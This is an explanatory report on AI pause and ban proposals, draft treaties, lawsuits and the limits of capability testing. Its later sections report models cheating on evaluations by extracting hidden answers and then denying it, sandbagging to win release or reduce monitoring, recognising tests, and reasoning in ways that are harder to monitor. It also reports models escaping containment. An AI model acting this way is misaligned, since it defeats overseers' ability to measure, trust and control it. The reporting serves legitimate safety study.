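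Mathur says Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 technical employees, including some senior team leaders, to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. The company has also set up highly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models. Before adopting a major advance in training methods, it now assesses whether the advance would make models less safe or harder to monitor. Mathur also puts the number of security problems that Anthropic has discovered and repaired in its own systems at over 18,000, but that number doesn't show how serious the problems were or how many remain.

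*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei expects the smaller-scale research that continues during the delay to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The next model may therefore be delayed by less than six weeks, depending on how much of the research needs a full-size training run.

The release pause is a separate measure, and accounts of its extent differ. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes it more narrowly as covering some frontier models. Rojas adds that the pause lasts until Anthropic's classifiers are better at detecting misuse. The pause does not affect models already on sale, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2,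 which came out on 9 November. Anthropic has also limited the full internal deployment of one frontier model until it has done more tests.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can tell when it begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The article also points out that Anthropic had already told investors, in a stock-market filing of 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". The article accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. METR, which now has employees inside Anthropic, could in principle confirm the dates.

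Critics also questioned the timing, because Anthropic's shares had begun trading only 11 days before the second essay appeared. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. This is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost the company little, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Amodei maintains that six weeks is substantial and that delaying internal and commercial launches of models has been costly.

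### How the proposals compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Perplexity, with other evaluations | Time since training, risk assessments and capability thresholds |
| Condition for continuing | A milestone in monitoring | The end of the wait, and enough safety for the model's capabilities |
| Who decides | Developers agree on common standards; society decides how far AI should exceed people | Legislators set the rules, and regulators can block a model |
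| Legal force sought | A shared industry standard | A binding law |
| What the company has done itself | Published its perplexity scores | Begun a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining |
| What is missing | The first limit, the monitoring milestone, who checks and the penalty | A specific measure and level for the capability thresholds |

OpenAI's limit would stop a developer for as long as monitoring remained inadequate. Unless an agency extends it, Anthropic's waiting period ends on a fixed date, even if researchers have learned nothing about the model. This makes it easier to enforce, because an inspector needs only the date training finished and a record of how staff used the model afterwards. Amodei's fifth principle would supply the missing safety condition, but it needs a measure of capability. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests to perplexity, but Mowshowitz complained on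 the day Amodei's second essay came out that the company had not named a specific test.

The proposals could therefore work together. A law could require the wait for every major new model and use perplexity, alongside tests of particular abilities, to decide when a developer has to stop and demonstrate better safeguards. Neither company has proposed this combination. No other developer had been reported as agreeing to Pachocki's limits when The Vanguard USA published *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI cites the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

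### Capture, competition and the length of the delay

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that Amodei has explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam also expects that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams will let those companies shape the rules and keep others out.

Two features of Amodei's plan are evidence against the charge that it serves Anthropic. It covers frontier developers rather than start-ups that use their models, and it would leave companies exposed to state laws and lawsuits, when an established company might be expected to seek protection from both. But a new company that wanted to build a frontier model would still face the full cost of compliance. Le Pogam's worry about officials is also reasonable. A federal court found in August that the government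 had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and the power to stop a training run would give regulators another way to punish critics. Clear thresholds, published reasons and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder.

Another objection is that rivals will continue development. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A US law would make Google wait too, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that leading US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead or an eighth of a twelve-month one. One such delay would leave most of the lead intact, but repeated delays could eliminate it unless China slows down as well. Amodei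 therefore wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against the theft of models.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the plan is far too small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the US lead is much shorter than that, he thinks such a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the US was serious, and then negotiate.

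Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits and because he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason is an argument against a unilateral pause, whereas Lifland proposes a pause that leads to an agreement. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long alignment will take. A series of waiting periods might provide much of the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk, but 60 to 90 days per model will not be enough if alignment takes many years. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, and to explain how Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely.

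### Why withholding a model does not make it safe

Pausing a release keeps the public from misusing a model, but someone can still steal its weights, it can misbehave while staff use it, and it can help build a more dangerous successor. If a company withholds its best model for six months but uses it for research, the gap between its internal and public models will grow while its rivals and the public see no new product.

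Amodei recognises this in his proposals. His risk assessments would cover internal use, and his waiting period applies whether or not the company has released the model. Anthropic's new restricted clusters are meant to make theft harder, and the company has kept even its own staff from full use of one model. But each measure deals with a different danger. The 14-day wait does not protect against theft, and once the company has cleared a model for internal use, the wait allows safety researchers to run it even though nobody yet understands its behaviour well.

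The wait also begins only after training. The OpenAI model that reached an outside chatbot in September was still in training, so even a 90-day wait would not have applied to it. Preventing such an incident depends on Amodei's first two principles, which would require a company to assess its monitoring and security before training, and under which a regulator could refuse to let the training start.

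## Proposals to ban superintelligence, and the case against limits

OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's waiting period would both let developers build more capable models after meeting some condition, and Amodei rejects a complete halt. Other researchers and campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence until scientists know how to control it. In November 2026, four non-profits asked a California court to stop five companies from building anything more capable than what they already have.

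### From a six-month pause to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company did so.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a ban with no fixed period. Its signatories want governments to forbid superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited living scientists, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. Mowshowitz cites the organisers' polling in *New Statement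 Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, on his blog thezvi. In that polling, 64% agreed with the proposal and 5% supported the status quo.

Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* argues that AI tools could help solve major problems without superintelligence. But it doesn't specify which training runs a developer should cancel, so a company could keep training stronger models and claim each time that the latest one is not superintelligent. Someone would also have to decide how many dissenting scientists a "broad consensus" can include.

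A month earlier, on 22 September 2025, another coalition had launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The OECD counts among the first signatories more than 50 organisations and 200 prominent individuals, including former heads of state. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits that inspectors could check and states would enforce. The organisers left the choice of limits to governments but gave examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and a ban on systems that copy themselves without human permission. At the start of December 2026, governments had announced no such agreement. The EU's prohibitions bind only those who do business in the EU, and the White House accord is voluntary.

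### Why the limit would have to come first

People usually make a dangerous technology safer by studying its failures. After a plane crash, for example, investigators look for the cause and engineers change the next plane. A system much more capable than people might prevent them from correcting it, so they might not get the chance to learn from its first serious failure. If nobody knows beforehand how to control such a system, building one to find out whether it is dangerous risks everyone's lives. The limit therefore has to stop developers before they build it.

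This argument has four premises, and each has its critics:

1. Developers could soon build such a system with something like present methods. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks these methods will not get there.
2. Developers will not know how to control it by then. Amodei believes that companies can build powerful AI safely, and some researchers expect AI systems to do much of the necessary alignment research.
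3. A failure could be irreversible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to correct mistakes.
4. The possible harm outweighs the cost of delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom disputes this for people alive today, even though his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger known.

The argument for a ban doesn't require certainty that superintelligence would be disastrous. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks.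 However, the survey percentages are opinions that can't be checked against past cases, because no one has yet built a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues are also sceptical about having AI do the alignment research, because an early system may be too weak to solve the problem and one strong enough may already be dangerous. Their objection is strongest if the research has to succeed in a single step. It is weaker if each generation of AI can help make a slightly stronger one safe, though errors could then pass from one generation to the next.

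The third premise often relies on the idea that an AI could improve itself very quickly. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that a system can gain only so much by rewriting itself, because its ability to predict the world also depends on its data and computing power. This makes a sudden takeover by an isolated program less likely. The argument is less reassuring about companies that keep giving their systems more data and chips.

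### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft treaty turns the general demand for a ban into rules about computing power, chips and research. The United States and China would lead a coalition, control its executive council at first, and press other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused without the rest of the world, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

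The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free of controls. Training the larger gpt-oss model took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would have prohibited it. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

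Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but only two weeks to reach 10^22. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out runs that require approval without getting it.

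Better training methods would gradually make these limits ineffective, as they do the EU's threshold. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run that needs 16 chips today would need about five in a year, two in two years and only one in three. Some advances are also sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years' worth of progress at once.

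The treaty would therefore also forbid research towards more capable general AI. The authors dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits effective. The research ban is the treaty's most intrusive part, because a person can develop a new training method with a notebook and a few small experiments.

The coalition would use export controls against countries outside the treaty, and diplomacy and sanctions against anyone who worked towards superintelligence. If those failed, members could disrupt the project by other means, possibly sabotage or force. The restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agreement among experts that the methods work. Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to accept the full treaty and suggest starting with confidence-building and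 transparency measures.

### What inspectors would have to check

| What each state must prove | Proposed means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It has no secret stock of AI chips | Sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers, surprise inspections | Companies have already sold many chips without tracking them |
| Its chips are not training forbidden models | Inspectors on site, and later tamper-resistant devices in the chips | The devices are not ready |
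| Approved training uses only permitted methods | Inspectors compare each run with a list | They may see commercial or military secrets |
| Its scientists are not doing forbidden research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Small experiments leave few physical traces |

Large training runs are the easiest to find, since they need thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, and few companies can make the chips. It is harder to tell what a known data centre is doing. In reinforcement learning, for example, the computers spend much of their time running the model as it attempts tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors would therefore need access to the computers.

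Research is even harder to monitor, because inspectors can't count ideas as they can count chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, which makes interviews feasible. But a state that wanted to cheat could have some of them work in secret.

The US and China have so far agreed to much less. Axios and Reuters reported that on 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. An incident channel could help if one country's AI agents attack computers in the other, because each government could ask whether the attack was deliberate. The channel would not let either country inspect the other's data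 centres.

### The lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful and unfair business practices.

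The four groups accuse the companies of interfering with other people's computers and of creating a public nuisance, which legally means harming the public's health or enjoyment. They quote the companies' leaders on the danger and cite the attack on Hugging Face and several later incidents, including a false report that an AI agent allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police. California normally allows private parties to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat.

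The plaintiffs claim that the companies know of "no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They also rely on a California law that prevents a developer from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously, as Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. They want an immediate order forbidding each company to develop or deploy a system more capable than its best current one.

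Filing the suit did not stop any work, and according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, nothing changes for users unless the court grants an order. To write that order, a judge would have to decide whether a new model that is better at programming but worse at biology counts as more capable. The order would also block a stronger model with much better safeguards, while developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could keep building.

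State governments have asked courts for narrower orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI and asked for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they share human values. A court could supervise Florida's condition more easily, because it can check whether an outside body is present, while checking whether models share human values would require alignment science that doesn't yet exist.

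### Doubts about present methods

LeCun disputes the first premise, arguing that language models learn mainly by predicting text and so understand the physical world poorly and have little ability to plan. He wants researchers to build systems that learn how the world works and predict the results of their actions. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

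If he is right, nobody is close to superintelligence, and a ceiling on training would block useful models without preventing much danger. But recent models do far more than early chatbots did, including answering open mathematics problems and breaking into other companies' computers. Neither ability proves that a model understands the physical world, but a model could cause serious harm online without understanding it as people do. A different approach might also need so much less computation that a treaty built around large data centres would miss it. Scher and colleagues share this worry, which is one reason they want to restrict research too.

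### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. They argue that the later steps take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and hospitals, banks and airlines cannot adopt unreliable systems without risking lives or money. The delay gives society time to find and fix faults.

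Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do little harm if its owner gives it few permissions, monitors what it does and can shut it off. Companies already control powerful machines and untrustworthy staff in similar ways. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see control as an engineering problem with many partial solutions, and think AI development can proceed without a perfect alignment method.

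They would put most defences where the harm occurs. An email provider can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, but the AI's developer often cannot tell a fraudulent message from an honest one. Governments would also protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents and fund defenders. These measures help even if forecasts about superintelligence are wrong. Restricting AI to a few developers would be hard to enforce as models get cheaper. It would also make everyone depend on those few, so a single failure could do more damage.

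The attack on Hugging Face offers evidence for both sides. Slow adoption did not protect the company, which had not adopted OpenAI's test models, and OpenAI's controls on those models failed. Yet Hugging Face defended itself partly with an open model that a strict ban would have made unavailable.

Scher and colleagues reply that defence may be too slow or too expensive for some dangers, especially biological weapons. This argument is strong for a new virus, since vaccines take months to develop and distribute, but weaker for hacking, where a software company can repair a flaw for all its users at once. Scher and colleagues are most afraid of a system that people can no longer correct, and resilience would not help against that. But if such a system is impossible or very distant, the treaty would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit.

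### China, competition and concentrated power

The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale, for fear of falling behind China, according to Hindustan Times. Trump wants companies to police themselves, though Boston 25 News adds that he has expressed some openness to more guardrails. Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November, stress the need for regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary. ETV Bharat reported in September that he pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

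Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can hold back a risky model without a common rule, but not that every company will, or that they will recognise the danger in time. The competition argument is strong against the lawsuit, which would restrain only American companies. It doesn't work against the treaty, because MIRI's researchers agree that a pause by one country would fail and want China bound by the same limits. The objection to their proposal is that China might sign the treaty and cheat.

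Critics also fear the institutions that would enforce a ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a strong system of control could push the world towards totalitarianism. If governments exempted national security work from a ban, development might move from companies to armed forces, with less public scrutiny and a greater danger of coups. A temporary ban could also become permanent, especially if it were global, leaving nowhere for development to continue.

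Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Their treaty would prevent that and leave time to design better institutions. But it would also give the governments of the US and China new powers over chips and researchers. After the US government's dispute with Anthropic, it is reasonable to fear that even a democracy might abuse such powers. Joint decisions by several countries, a narrow mandate and published procedures would reduce this danger, though secret inspections and intelligence work would limit how much the public could see.

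### The cost of later cures

Bostrom's main argument for building superintelligence fairly soon is that about 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that people could control might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching superintelligence kills everyone at once with probability x, an immediate launch lengthens the average life as long as

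(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time and asks how long to wait. For a launch after t years, the average remaining life is

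years lived before the launch + share of people still alive × chance of success × 1,400

In one of his cases, the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and about 2.5% of people die each year while they wait. The best time to launch is then 9.4 years from now. The other figures here follow from his formula.

| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Average remaining life |
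|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
| 9.4 | 19% | 79% | 910 years |
| 20 | 6% | 61% | 813 years |
| 50 | 0.3% | 29% | 429 years |

At first, waiting a year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, which outweighs the deaths from ordinary causes during that year. After 9.4 years, waiting another year would lower the risk by only about 2 points. By then the launch has an 81% chance of success, so the 2.5% of people who die during that extra year lose about as much in total as the others gain.

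Small changes to the assumptions can change the best launch time a lot. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting helps so little. If people also value future years 3% less for each year of delay, the best choice is to wait 29 years. In the worked case, if success brought 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the formula would give a wait of almost 20 years.

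The right time to launch superintelligence also differs from person to person. Someone who is 80 or seriously ill may not live to see a later launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. A government using his model would have to decide whose interests count most, and it would be deciding for people in other countries too.

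The model counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent all future generations. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and notes that his 2003 research found that very long delays could be justified if they reduced the risk of extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's support for faster development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. However, counting future people does not always favour delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence might protect humanity from other catastrophes, such as engineered diseases. In that case, delay reduces the total danger only if the risk from AI is high compared with these other risks.

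Bostrom does not think his models justify any particular policy, but he favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Researchers could learn much more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors. Under the treaty, by contrast, nobody would train such a system until alignment is solved. A late pause works only if developers can contain the system while they study it, and in July 2026 OpenAI failed to contain much weaker models during a test.

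Bostrom nevertheless sees some room for a limited agreement. If American and Chinese developers were equally close to building dangerous systems, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. This would be much easier to check than the full treaty, because an idle data centre uses far less electricity than a busy one, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was computing.

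## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

Developers can't directly test whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because they would have to let a novice try. Instead, they test something safer and easier to score, then infer from the result whether the model has the dangerous ability.

### From a score to an ability

According to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who co-authored a later laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of virologists on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. Even an accurate score would show that o3 could help a novice grow a virus only if the questions cover what usually goes wrong in a laboratory and o3 had not seen the answers in training. The novice would also have to ask o3 the right questions, notice when an answer was wrong and have the manual skill to follow the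 right ones.

A low score can also mislead, because the testers may have written poor instructions, given the model too few tools or stopped too early. Tests of safeguards can mislead in a similar way. An Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, argues that a model's refusal rate on single requests may not show how it behaves over a long conversation, where a user can change the context gradually.

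### Why it is harder to rule an ability out

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the model didn't do it that time, with those instructions and tools. To rule the ability out, testers need many failures and a good reason to think that nobody else could get the model to do it.

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, testers can reject only those values of p that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely. The highest success rate they cannot reject is therefore

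p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 failures in 30 trials, this gives 9.5%. The last column below shows what that rate would mean for an attacker who can try ten times.

| Trials, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1% |

Ruling out a success rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a success. That is affordable for some computer tasks. AISI's simulated network attack cost $85 a run with a Claude model, so 299 runs would cost about $25,000. Running that many trials is much harder when each one needs a person in a laboratory for several weeks.

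The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. If the testers' instructions are bad, all 299 trials may fail for the same reason, and a competent attacker may succeed on the first attempt.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested uplift with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

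The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

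The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the models had no effect.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added a combined analysis. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

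The upper end of that interval, a 2.6-fold increase, is probably the most useful figure for setting a limit, since it indicates that a very large effect from these models is unlikely. But an increase of that size would still raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 17%, and because Anthropic doesn't define "significantly assist", it is unclear whether that would be too much.

The trial is also less informative about the models of late 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few days. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, a weakness that later biology tools have reduced. The participants also may not have got the most out of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating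 their result as a worst-case estimate. No comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026 appears to have come out by the start of December.

Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that interval is slightly above the top of the laboratory interval. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. The difference between the two settings suggests that people find it hard to turn correct advice into working experiments, so a developer that relied only on written tests could badly overestimate the danger. It could also underestimate the danger later, if people become better at using the models.

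### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to count cheating

Software tasks avoid the problem of human skill, because the model does the work itself. METR uses them to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating.

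METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
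| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

None of the three counts is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for writing software when it only found the answer. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

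If a law stopped development at a time horizon of 50 hours, Sol would be below the limit by METR's usual method and above it by the other two. The law would need a rule about cheating as well as a number, and legislators would have to write that rule before anyone knew which models it would affect. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so even with such a rule, two competent testers could get different results from the same model.

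METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach is reasonable, but a court or a competitor would find an expert judgement harder to check than a test score.

Models other than Sol also cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in a set of AISI hacking tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

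### Tests that every new model passes

A test stops being useful for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold once the best models all get nearly full marks. Two models that score 100% may still differ greatly in ability, because the test doesn't measure what they can do beyond its hardest tasks. OpenAI faced this problem when Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building exploits.

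Biology tests used to show clearly that a model had not crossed the threshold, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to replace one. The trial's co-author, writing for METR, says that models now beat experts on most of these tests, and that most tests seem to last only months before this happens. This left Anthropic in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

Replacements are expensive. By the same post's estimates, two leading sets of biology questions cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million to make, and the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. The trial also took a team of four more than a year to organise, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

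### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often do this, and point out that it undermines test results if the models behave differently in real use. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

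OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real cases. Yet they behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

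The likely reason is that many models misidentified what OpenAI was testing. When a model correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, it respected them 61% of the time, compared with 23% when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material. OpenAI cautions that it could match test runs to real cases only roughly and that six models is a small sample. The result still shows that a model's awareness of being tested can make it look either more or less dangerous.

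Researchers disagree about how much the effect matters. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, that it has already influenced alignment test results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which it made little difference whether a model said it was being tested. Both may be right, since a model that recognises a test may not act on it, or may act on it without saying so.

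For capability thresholds, the main worry is "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse on a test. A model that recognises a hacking test still produces a useful score if it tries its hardest. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that a model might underperform because someone told it to, or to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. The company also thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect. Alignment tests are more vulnerable to this than capability tests, because they measure what a model chooses to do, and a badly aligned model would have a reason to behave well when observed.

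### Less to read in the model's reasoning

Testers often detect cheating or evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works less well if the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. On 2 December 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which concludes that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

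AISI measures, among other things, how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported that their newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

Greater ability is only part of the cause. According to the Russian edition of Inc., OpenAI studied its models from GPT-5 to Astra and also blamed the models' design, the training methods and the pressure to save computation. Developers can keep some monitorability by paying more to run a smaller model that reasons at length, which is easier to monitor and can sometimes match a larger model that writes little. In OpenAI's tests, models with more control over what they wrote were not better at evading monitors, so AISI's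 figures measure a growing risk more than actual concealment.

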